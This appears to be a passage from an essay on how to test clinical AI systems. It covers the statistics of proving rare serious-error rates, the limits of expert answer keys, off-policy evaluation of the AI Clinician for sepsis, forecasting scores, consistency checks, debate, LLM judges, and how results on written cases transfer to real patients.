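Suppose a system makes a serious error with probability p in each case, and that the cases are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in the next no more or less likely. The chance of getting through n cases without a serious error is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system has come through n cases cleanly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is the value of p for which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

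p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, testers need about 30,000 cases without a serious error to show that such errors occur in fewer than one case in 10,000. The published tests are far too small to support claims of this kind. A system that made no severe error in any of NOHARM's 100 cases would have shown only that its rate was probably below 3%. A perfect score on Microsoft's 304 cases would lower that bound to about 1%. Rewording the same cases ten times doesn't multiply the evidence by ten, because variants of a case are not independent.

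A good system may also fail the test by bad luck. If its true rate is one in 30,000, three times better than the claim, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 cases cleanly. Allowing some errors makes the test fairer but longer. With one error allowed, the equation becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05,

which gives n ≈ 4.74/p, or about 47,000 cases for the same bound.

| Serious errors allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | True rate that would pass nine times in ten |
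|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 285,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 1 in 89,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 1 in 33,000 |

Testers have to decide before they start how many errors to allow. Otherwise they can keep adding cases after each failure until the result looks good.

These figures are for one overall rate. To show the same bound separately in each of 20 patient groups, testers need 20 × 30,000 = 600,000 clean cases. To be 95% confident that all 20 bounds hold at once, they need about 1.2 million, because the 5% risks of a wrong conclusion in each group add up. Small groups are the hardest to test. If one patient in 100 is pregnant, a hospital that tests the system on everyone who arrives needs about 3 million patients to include 30,000 pregnant ones.

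Comparing a system with doctors sounds less demanding, and for a large improvement it is. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation on self-driving cars, give a formula for the number of trials needed to show that a new failure rate, λ₁, is below an existing rate, λ₀:

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))².

The constant 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the new system better to 5%, and 0.842 gives a system that really has the lower rate an 80% chance of passing. If λ₀ is the disputed 0.3% rate of serious harm in emergency departments, testing a system that halves it takes about 4,100 patients. Testing one that cuts it by a fifth takes 41,000, which is more than the 30,000 cases, all free of serious harm, that would prove a rate thirty times lower than the doctors'.

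Even these numbers are enough only if the doctors' rate is known exactly. If a trial has to measure that rate in a control group, detecting the smaller improvement takes over 90,000 patients in each arm. The doctors' rate also changes over time, particularly if they start using AI. Kalra and Paddock make the same point about drivers, whose death rate per mile in America fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

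### What testing alone cannot show

Testing would take too long to confirm much lower error rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

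They then looked at whether engineers could speed this up by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, but the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini saw similar diminishing returns in a military-style command system, where twelve times as much testing made failures only 3.7 times rarer. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the ones that remain are the hardest to find. Repairs can also introduce new faults, which could make the system much worse.

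Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. If an observer starts with no idea of how reliable a system is and sees it work for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will work for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 30,000 cases without a serious error, there is an even chance that the first one will occur in the next 30,000, and about a 3% chance that there will be none in the next million. A record that seems excellent in one hospital is therefore weak evidence that a system will be safe when it soon treats a whole country.

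Kalra and Paddock found the same problem with self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so by the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years. To show a 20% improvement, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars were no worse, and the fleet could drive that in two months.

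Clinical AI is easier to test than cars or aircraft. Butler and Finelli recognise an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. A flight computer takes in data ten times a second, so even a tiny chance of failure each time adds up within hours. A diagnostic system might make one important decision per patient, and with enough computers it could work through 30,000 written cases in a day. There is therefore enough computing power to test for an error rate below one in 10,000, but probably not one in 10 million, which would take 30 million cases without a serious error.

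Marking the answers is much harder. Butler and Finelli warn that checking each output often takes longer than producing it, and by 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought that cheap computing had shifted the main doubt from the length of a test to the reliability of its answers. If three specialists each spent 20 minutes on all 30,000 cases, they would need 30,000 hours, or about 17 working years. Even if their joint verdict were wrong only once in 1,000 cases, about 30 verdicts would be wrong, whereas a system exactly at the limit would be expected to make three serious errors. These estimates assume that specialists are able to judge the cases.

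### Adding what is already known

The calculations so far assume that nobody knows anything about the system before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that engineers usually know something, and that ignoring it wastes evidence. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a limited statement of prior belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this target". Many different detailed beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion, so that hidden optimistic assumptions don't affect the result.

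Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a target ε, and let p be the looser bound that the tester wants to prove. After n clean cases, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least approximately

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In this worst case, the system either just meets its target or just misses the bound, and each clean case makes the first possibility more likely. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues found that 90% prior confidence in a very strict target reduced the number of clean miles required from 275 million to 69 million, while 10% prior confidence raised it to 476 million.

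The following figures apply the same mathematics to a clinical system. The target is one serious error in a million cases, and the claim to prove, at 95% confidence, is that the rate is at most one in 10,000.

| What the tester believes beforehand | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (rule of three) | 30,000 |
| 90% sure the system meets the target | 7,500 |
| 10% sure the system meets the target | 52,000 |
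| After those 7,500 cases, 99% sure that an updated version is no worse | 2,100 more |
| After those 7,500 cases, 80% sure that an updated version is no worse | 19,300 more |

The result therefore depends mostly on the prior belief, which needs a good reason behind it. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple backup system that can stop the vehicle safely and that engineers can check by conventional means. It is much harder to think of a clinical equivalent. A pharmacy program can block an impossible dose, but no simple backup can detect that a plausible diagnosis is wrong. A tester who is only 10% confident that an LLM meets the target would need more cases than the rule of three requires. The method also requires more evidence than RAND's approach once failures occur. In one example with 43 deaths, it required about 16 times as many miles. Even unlimited driving without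 failures cannot support a claim stricter than the original target.

Moving a system to a new place raises a similar problem to updating it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the method to a vehicle that moves to an easier area. In a worked example with 200 clean tests in the new area, adding 1,000 from the old area raised confidence only from 84% to about 90%, and more tests from the old area would have added very little. A hospital in Leeds should give some weight to a clean record in Boston, but more cases from Boston would eventually add little.

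### Approving first and watching afterwards

Drug regulators accept that they will miss rare harms before approval. *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1994), a guideline from the international body that coordinates drug rules, suggests that about 1,500 people should take a new medicine before approval if it is meant for long-term use in conditions that don't threaten life. By the rule of three, if none of them suffers a particular harm, it could still affect up to one patient in 500. Regulators approve the drug if trials show enough benefit, then collect reports of side effects and add warnings or remove it if necessary. The painkiller bromfenac was sold in the United States for about a year before its maker withdrew it in 1998, after some patients' livers failed.

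Aviation works in a similar way, despite its billion-hour target. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that when a new aircraft type is certified, regulators need confidence only in the first six months of flights by a small fleet. If those go well, the record supports a larger fleet for the next six months, and so on. Zabolotnii and colleagues propose that clinical AI start by only raising alerts, then make recommendations that doctors review, and finally act within narrow limits if its record justifies it.

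This seems to me the most convincing reply to the demand for proof in advance, but it has drawbacks. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini answered a critic who thought RAND's 100-car fleet was silly, because 100,000 cars in ordinary use would take 14 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles needed for one of its estimates. Strigini replied that a regulator can't use a good record after mass use to decide whether to allow mass use in the first place. Early adoption can also shift risk from future users to present ones. In medicine, the first patients would take on more risk so that later ones could have a safer system.

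Monitoring also works less well for diagnosis than for drugs. Liver failure is easy to notice, and doctors know to ask what the patient has been taking. But most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, and a patient whose cancer the system missed may turn up at another hospital a year later, where nobody connects the cancer to the earlier consultation. If the system handles a million consultations a month, it will have handled 12 million more by then. Voluntary reports would not be enough, so somebody would have to follow up a sample of all patients, including those who seemed fine, and expand use slowly enough for even the slowest important errors to come to light.

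The records also need to separate different types of error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides when a car should intervene to avoid danger. They found that even a cautious analysis can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions if the log counts failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers. A hospital that records only "AI error" would have the same problem, because an unnecessary scan and a missed clot would each count as one error.

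### One model, millions of patients

Doctors' mistakes are partly independent. If two doctors each miss 5% of clots, and their mistakes are fully independent, both will miss only one clot in 400. A second copy of the same model doesn't add this protection, because it will mostly miss the same clots as the first. Models choose words partly at random, so the two copies' answers will differ slightly, but this doesn't fill a gap in what the model learned.

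Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one clot in ten is hard to spot, and that each of two systems misses half of the hard ones and none of the others. Each system then misses 5% of all clots. Even if chance alone decides which hard clots each system misses, both miss 2.5% of all clots, ten times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent.

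Doctors also share errors, because they learn from the same textbooks and find the same cases difficult, but a widely used model's errors are shared much more widely. One doctor's mistaken belief about clots in pregnancy affects that doctor's patients, and a colleague may notice it. If a model used everywhere had the same belief, it would affect every pregnant patient on the same day, and the doctors who might have noticed may have come to rely on the model. Even if the average number of errors were the same, the model would carry a much greater risk of a single very large disaster, which is a better reason for a strict ceiling on serious errors than scale alone.

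One advantage of using a single model is that a test of it covers every copy, and developers can correct a fault in all of them at once. Nobody has ever tested an individual doctor on 30,000 cases, and a hospital that did so would learn nothing about its other doctors.

But the correction produces a new version, and the old test results apply to it only if someone can show that nothing important got worse. Otherwise, the count of clean cases restarts at zero. A developer that updates its model four times a year would then need 120,000 clean cases a year to keep showing a serious error rate below one in 10,000, or 2.4 million to show this for each of 20 patient groups.

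## Who can check an answer that no doctor would have reached?

Testers can count a system's errors only if somebody can recognise them. Today a doctor or a panel of doctors usually does this, which works well as long as they know more than the system does. Jack Gallifant and Danielle Bitterman warned in *NEJM AI* in 2025 that tests scored against experts stop working once a system exceeds the experts. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) raises the same problem for AI in general, where people may have to evaluate a system on tasks they can't complete themselves.

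The problem is milder when doctors can recognise a good answer they would never have found. In Microsoft's hand sanitiser case, a doctor who hadn't thought of the possibility could still have asked the patient about it and ordered a test. The problem is much worse when doctors can't judge the answer even after seeing it. If a system recommends half the usual amount of fluid for a patient in septic shock, no test can show that day whether this will help the patient or kill them.

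### How a panel limits the score

Suppose the question is whether a patient has a clot, yes or no, and an expert panel is right in 85% of cases. A system that is right in a fraction *a* of cases agrees with the panel when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

agreement = 0.85a + 0.15(1 − a).

| System | True accuracy | Score against the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 85% |
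| Better than the panel | 95% | 81.5% |
| As good as the panel, with independent errors | 85% | 74.5% |
| Copies the panel | 85% | 100% |

A system that copies the panel's answers scores highest, so training a system to maximise this score pushes it towards repeating the panel's mistakes. The test also understates real differences in accuracy, because each percentage point of true accuracy adds only 0.7 points to the score. If the panel were right just 60% of the time, it would add 0.2.

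In principle, testers could solve the formula for *a* to recover the system's true accuracy. But they would have to know how often the panel is right, and the errors would have to be independent, which is unlikely when doctors and LLMs have learned from the same literature. Without independence, a score is consistent with a wide range of true accuracies. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one side is right whenever the system and the panel disagree. Suppose the panel is right 85% of the time and the system scores 90%, so they disagree on 10% of cases. The system's true accuracy is 95% if it is right in all of those cases, and 75% if the panel is.

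Doctors on a panel also disagree with each other. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each labelled, and took the majority label as the correct answer. It then scored three other radiologists and several AI models against those answers. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices visible on the X-ray, the three other radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98 when the original five were unanimous, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 were more than 22 points behind. When the five had split three to two, the three radiologists fell to 0.72 while the models stayed at about 0.76. The models therefore outscored the radiologists only on the images where the answer key was least reliable, a pattern that a single average over all the images would have hidden.

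Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately by how much the experts agreed. This is a good way to expose a system that is worse than doctors, but it can't identify one that is better. A better system's most valuable answers would be correct ones in cases where all five radiologists agree and are wrong, and the method treats the radiologists' labels in those cases as the most certain. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) found that experts often differed more from each other than AI models differed from the experts' consensus, and it proposes comparing a system with the whole range of expert opinion. This is fairer to a system that agrees with a respectable minority of experts, but an answer outside the range still counts against it.

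### Settling the disputed cases

Testers can concentrate on the cases where a system and a panel disagree, because only those cases determine whether the system is better. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, did this at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists reviewed the records of 300 patients, including scans and laboratory results, and agreed on a diagnosis for each. Ten LLMs diagnosed the same patients. The team then gave its two most senior panels 20 cases where the models' consensus differed most from the specialists' diagnosis, and showed them both answers.

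Three LLMs rated every diagnosis from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the senior panels' verdict. GPT-5.1 scored 3.29, the original specialists 2.57 and the doctors who had treated the patients 2.25. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the specialists, but only the leads of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were unlikely to be due to chance.

This is some of the best available evidence that an answer key can make AI look worse than it is. The specialists judged that the models gave dangerous answers in 10% to 18% of cases, but they may have been wrong about some of these. However, the 20 cases were the most extreme disagreements out of 300, so they reveal little about the rest. The senior doctors might also have been swayed by fluent answers. Elangovan and colleagues argue that an adjudicator's verdict is just another expert opinion, since a different adjudicator might decide otherwise. Outpatient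 scans taken after discharge could have settled some of the disputes without relying on seniority, but the Johannesburg team excluded them.

While looking into the disputed cases, the team also found that the images of radiology reports it had given the models were too small to read. It had to run everything again, and readable reports improved most models' scores.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion

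The main alternatives to a panel are physical evidence of disease, the later course of the illness and a randomised comparison.

| Reference standard | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Whether the system agrees with good doctors | Cases where the system is right and the panel is wrong |
| Biopsy or autopsy | Whether a disease was present, whatever the doctors believed | Diseases in patients whom nobody biopsied, and whether treatment would have helped |
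| Later course of illness | Diseases that everyone missed and that later became obvious | Illnesses that cleared up alone or that treatment changed |
| Randomised comparison | Whether patients do better when doctors follow the system | Which individual decisions were right |

A biopsy can prove every doctor wrong, but doctors decide who gets one. Suppose 1,000 patients have a lump, and doctors biopsy 100 of them and find 30 cancers. A new system would also have picked 20 other patients, ten of whom have cancer. Testers who score the system only on the 100 existing biopsies will miss those ten. Finding them would mean doing biopsies on people whom no doctor suspects of having cancer, because an unproven system picked them. Biopsies can cause bleeding and infection, so this would need consent and a good reason. Autopsies avoid that risk, but people who die are a poor sample of all patients.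 A pathologist also has to interpret the tissue, so the check still depends partly on expert judgement.

Waiting to see how the patient does is a safer check on some diagnoses than on others. If a system rules out a clot in a breathless woman whom the doctors wanted to scan, and she is well three months later without treatment, she probably had no important clot. If the doctors give her a blood thinner and she is well, she may never have had a clot, or the drug may have worked. Slow diseases are even harder to check this way, because a tumour found two years later may not have existed at the first visit.

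In a randomised comparison, researchers assign each patient by chance to the system's plan or the doctor's, then count deaths or other outcomes in each group. This is the strongest standard for a system more capable than its examiners, because nobody has to know which plan was right for any particular patient. It works best if researchers randomise only patients for whom the two plans differ. If the plans agree for 90% of patients, an improvement of five percentage points among the rest becomes half a point overall, which takes a far larger trial to detect.

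A randomized trial is hardest to justify when the answer is most surprising. Doctors can accept assigning patients at random to one of two reasonable plans. They will rightly hesitate if they think one of the plans will kill the patient, and a correct answer beyond medical knowledge might look that way to them.

### Why treatment is harder than diagnosis

A scan could have shown whether a patient had a clot, but no scan or autopsy can show what would have happened if the doctor had chosen a different treatment. A patient who died after receiving two litres of fluid might have lived with one litre, or died sooner.

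Hospital records cover thousands of patients who had different treatments, but comparing those patients can mislead because doctors don't choose treatments at random. In the invented figures below, a drug cuts the death rate by a fifth in both severely and mildly ill patients, and doctors sensibly give it mostly to the severely ill.

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
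| Severely ill | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 8 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All patients | 500 | 168 (34%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Overall, the drug appears to almost double the death rate because doctors gave it more often to sicker patients, a problem statisticians call confounding. They can correct for it by comparing patients who were similarly ill, but only if the record contains everything that influenced the doctors' choice. If a doctor gave the drug because a patient looked grey and nobody wrote that down, the bias remains.

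### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to use old patient records to find better treatments than doctors choose is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Sepsis is a severe infection that damages the body's organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) still described the right balance between the two as a matter of debate, so sepsis was a good condition for testing whether AI could find an answer that doctors didn't have.

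The system learned from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. The researchers split as much as 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. Software grouped similar blocks into 750 patient states. Each state had 25 possible actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The system received a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if the patient died. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to find the action with the highest expected reward in each state.

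No patient had ever received treatment from the system, so the team had to estimate how well it would have done. This is called off-policy evaluation, because the data come from a different policy, the doctors'. The usual approach is to give more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the system would have done. Each patient's weight is a product over all the time blocks:

w = ∏ (probability that the system would choose the dose given) / (probability that doctors would choose it).

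The estimated value of the system's policy is the weighted average of the patients' rewards, Σwr / Σw. On 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, the system scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9, on a scale from −100 to +100. If the scores are roughly converted to survival rates, the system's policy would cut deaths by more than half. That would be a remarkable improvement in a disease for which, as Komorowski and colleagues note, new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

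One reason for doubt is that few patients' treatment matches the system's choices from start to finish. Suppose doctors had a 50% chance of choosing the system's preferred doses in each of the 18 four-hour blocks in 72 hours, independent of the other blocks. Only one patient in 262,144 would then match throughout, so the expected number in the whole test set would be less than one. The formula can also use partial matches if the system's policy allows some variation, but a few patients with very large weights can still largely determine the result.

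Real patients' treatment matched more often than that, partly because many needed little treatment. Vasopressor doses were close to the suggested doses 58% of the time. But patients received vasopressors only 17% of the time, so at least 41 of those 58 percentage points must come from periods when the patient was getting none. We can learn very little from such agreement about how to treat someone in severe shock, where advice is most useful.

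The team's other main evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the suggested ones, and rose as the gap widened. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (2020) describes an earlier sepsis system whose developers relied on the same kind of graph. But even a useless rule can produce part of this pattern. If the rule were that nobody should ever have vasopressors, the patients who matched it would mostly be those who were never in shock, and the largest gaps would belong to the sickest patients, so mortality would rise with the gap.

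Testing on data from separate hospitals guarded against the risk that the system had merely memorised quirks of the Boston data. It didn't remove confounding, since doctors in the other 128 hospitals also gave higher doses to sicker patients. The system also had the advantage of using some laboratory values before the treating doctors could have seen them. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge this and call for trials with real-time data.

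Russell Jeter and colleagues published a critique, and the team responded in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, wrote that sepsis systems of this type still faced "a severe evaluation challenge". They proposed a reward that also accounts for indicators in existing treatment guidelines. This may produce more sensible advice, but it brings medical opinion back into the standard for judging the system, so a system that rightly departs from the guidelines could score lower.

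*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) used 24 patient scenarios to measure how the AI Clinician's advice affects doctors' prescribing. This is useful to know before a hospital installs the system, but it can't show whether doctors should follow the advice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), a review of sepsis tools, covers reinforcement learning and causal methods, which try to estimate what would have happened under a different treatment. Better methods can adjust more carefully for what is in the record, but they all still have trouble with signs that a doctor saw and didn't record, such as a patient looking grey.

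### Scoring forecasts

One way to avoid the expert ceiling is to have a system predict something that anybody can later check, such as whether a patient will be alive in 90 days. Someone can look up the outcome in a death register without being cleverer than the system. A common measure of the forecasts' accuracy is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

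Suppose 20 of 100 patients die. A doctor who gave each of them a 20% chance of dying gets a Brier score of 0.16. A system gave 25 of the patients a 60% chance of dying, and 15 of them died. It gave the other 75 a chance of about 7%, and five died. Both sets of forecasts are well calibrated, but the system gets a better score, about 0.11, because it separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones. If it keeps doing this on new patients, that shows its forecasts contain information that the doctor's lack, even if neither the doctor nor the system can explain the difference.

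Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried this on medical data in *Learning the Natural History of Human Disease with Generative Transformers*. They trained a model on the health histories of about 400,000 people in Britain to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, then tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without adjusting it. Its accuracy was comparable to that of existing models built for single diseases. The breadth is impressive, but the comparison was with other statistical models, so it doesn't show that the model forecasts better than the best doctors.

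Good forecasts also don't guarantee good treatment. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a program that had learned from records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals treated these patients as emergencies and often sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide who could go home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that kept their death rate low.

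Enthusiasts sometimes skip this step. The essay *medicine with prescience*, by adityajain42, envisages a machine that learns to predict the course of patients' lives and then picks the actions that lead to the healthiest futures. Researchers can test the predictions by waiting to see what happens, but picking the best action also requires forecasts of what would happen under treatments the patient doesn't receive. The AI Clinician has the same problem. Forecasts of what will happen under a treatment are good evidence when they are tested in a trial that assigns the treatment at random. Researchers could register in advance which patients the system predicts will benefit, then check whether the treatment helped those patients more than the others.

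### Looking for contradictions

Answers that contradict each other can't all be right, so they reveal a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this idea to find mistakes in systems that may be better than their examiners. They found that a chess engine gave very different evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 made forecasts in which sporting records got worse over time, which is impossible. They also tested legal judgements, but not medical ones.

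The method is easy to adapt to medicine. Suppose a system gives a patient a 20% chance of a clot. It also gives a 30% chance that a blood test will be positive, a 60% chance of a clot if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Those last three figures imply an overall chance of

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%.

At least one of the four estimates must be wrong, and a tester can tell without a scan or a specialist. The tester could also compare the estimated chance of dying within 30 days with the chance within 90, or change the order in which the patient's symptoms are listed.

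Wu and colleagues have already done something similar with medical advice. They made ten variants of each NOHARM case by changing details that shouldn't have mattered, and every model did worse on the variants. The experts' answer key helped measure the harm, but a tester without one could at least have noticed when the advice changed.

A failed consistency check proves that something is wrong, but even a system that gives every patient the same forecast passes most checks, so passing proves much less. The checks may still help warn of inaccurate forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores once the events had happened. The paper tested general forecasting, so someone would have to show that the same relationship holds for patients before a hospital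 relied on it. The relationship might also weaken if developers trained systems to pass the checks.

Agreement between different models is also limited evidence that an answer is correct, because their errors overlap. In Johannesburg, different models' scores across cases typically correlated at about 0.59.

In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), Luning Sun and colleagues propose another way to test a system without a complete answer key. They would measure underlying abilities, such as reasoning and comprehension, and use them to predict how the system will do on new tasks. They cite an analysis in which three such abilities accounted for 82% of the variation in LLMs' results across 27 tasks. This approach could help testers predict which ordinary cases a system will fail, but nobody has checked whether the same abilities predict success when the correct answer is beyond any doctor's knowledge.

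### Debate and critique

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. Supporters hope that exposing a false argument is easier than defending it, so that a judge can choose well without being able to solve the problem alone. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and quote but the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

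A clinical version might have one system argue that a patient has a clot and another that she has pneumonia, each citing her record. This could work well when a few facts decide the matter. For example, the debater arguing for a clot could point out that she stopped taking her blood thinner last week, and the doctor could look it up. It would work badly when the evidence is a faint pattern in millions of records or in the pixels of a retinal photograph, because neither debater could show the doctor anything the doctor could verify. The reading experiment didn't test this kind of case, because the answer was always somewhere in the story.

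Some medical work has used parts of the idea. The simulated doctors in Microsoft's MAI-DxO argue with each other, but only to improve the answer, and no human judges between them. The senior panels in Johannesburg were closer to a debate because they saw two rival answers, but neither side rebutted the other. Neither experiment shows that a debate helps doctors identify a correct answer that they would otherwise reject. Researchers could test this now on cases with a firm biopsy result, hiding the result from judges who are too inexperienced to solve the cases themselves.

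AI-assisted critique is simpler, since a model only has to point out possible faults for a person to check. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLMs as judges in healthcare, describes an evaluation in which GPT-4o marked answers to medical questions. It flagged errors that the human reviewers had missed, such as drugs wrongly listed as asthma medicines, and helped cut the evaluation time from about six hours to 35 minutes. The sample was only 94 sets of questions and answers, and a single reviewer provided the comparison. But this kind of help needs relatively little trust, because a doctor who sees the objection can look up the drug.

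### Language models as judges

LLM judges are the most widely used of these methods in medicine, mainly because they are fast. Genovese and colleagues report a test in which an OpenAI model took 22 seconds to evaluate each summary of a patient's records, while doctors took about ten minutes, and their judgments agreed strongly. At that speed, the model could mark 30,000 cases in about eight days, instead of the years specialists would need.

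How well the judges do depends heavily on what they have to decide. When the correct diagnosis is available, the judge only has to decide whether two descriptions mean the same disease. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), an LLM doing this agreed with the doctors' consensus on all 100 sampled cases. Checking whether a fact appears in a summary is similarly well defined. On that task, *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) found that a jury of ten LLMs agreed with the majority of seven doctors at least as well as a single doctor did.

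LLMs are less reliable at judging harm. In a study that Genovese and colleagues summarise, five LLMs marked 1,080 answers to patients' questions. They matched the experts about 98% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but only 68% on whether important content was missing and 70% on how much harm the answer could do. These models were weaker than today's, but omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM, so a judge that misses them would make a dangerous system look safe.

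More recent comparisons between doctors and AI evaluators are also mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which ratings from more than 400 doctors differed substantially from those of AI evaluators on the same cases. In another study it cites, the best of five LLM judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped only a little.

The Johannesburg study had a more favourable result. Its three-model jury ranked diagnoses more like the original specialists did than a second human panel did, although that panel re-marked only 30 cases. But the jury was about a point harsher than the specialists on the five-point scale. By its own marks, 29 of GPT-5.1's 288 diagnoses were seriously unsafe. After the team adjusted the marks to match the specialists' and applied a cut-off that was stricter about what counted as unsafe, only one was. Both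 counts came from the same diagnoses, so anyone who wants to prove that serious errors are rare has to justify the marking scale as well as the number of cases.

Judges can also favour answers that resemble their own. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4 judge that rated summaries written by GPT-3.5 above human ones even when people preferred the human ones. Bassett and colleagues looked for this bias and found no sign that the jury's models favoured their own diagnoses. A subtler risk is a medical error shared by the judge and the system it marks, which the judge will approve even without favouritism.

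*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies used no human experts to validate their LLM judges, and another 21 used four or fewer. More doctors would help with ordinary errors, but the panel's accuracy would still limit the scores a judge can give correct answers. If a panel is right 85% of the time, a judge that has learned to agree with it perfectly will give a perfect system a score of 85%, just as the panel would.

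## Do results on written cases carry over to real patients?

Results on written cases have carried over only partly so far. Systems that do one narrow job, such as reading a photograph of the retina, have kept most of their accuracy in ordinary clinics. LLMs have improved what clinicians write in patients' records, but one of the first randomised trials to measure whether patients did better found no significant difference.

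### Narrow systems

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, software that uses eye photographs to determine whether a patient needs a specialist, with no doctor checking the result. The software's maker, IDx, was among the institutions behind the trial. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye damage at ten primary care offices, where the existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. For the reference standard, expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and a specialist centre graded them.

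Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had damage that needed attention, and IDx-DR caught 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, where it missed about 3% of cases, compared with about 13% in these patients.

Some of that rise reflects stricter grading. In the laboratory, experts had graded the same flat photographs the software was given, so damage that didn't show up in them could never count as a miss. The trial's reference images covered more than twice as much of the retina. But the clinic staff's photographs were also worse than an expert's, and the patients were less carefully selected. The software would face both difficulties in use.

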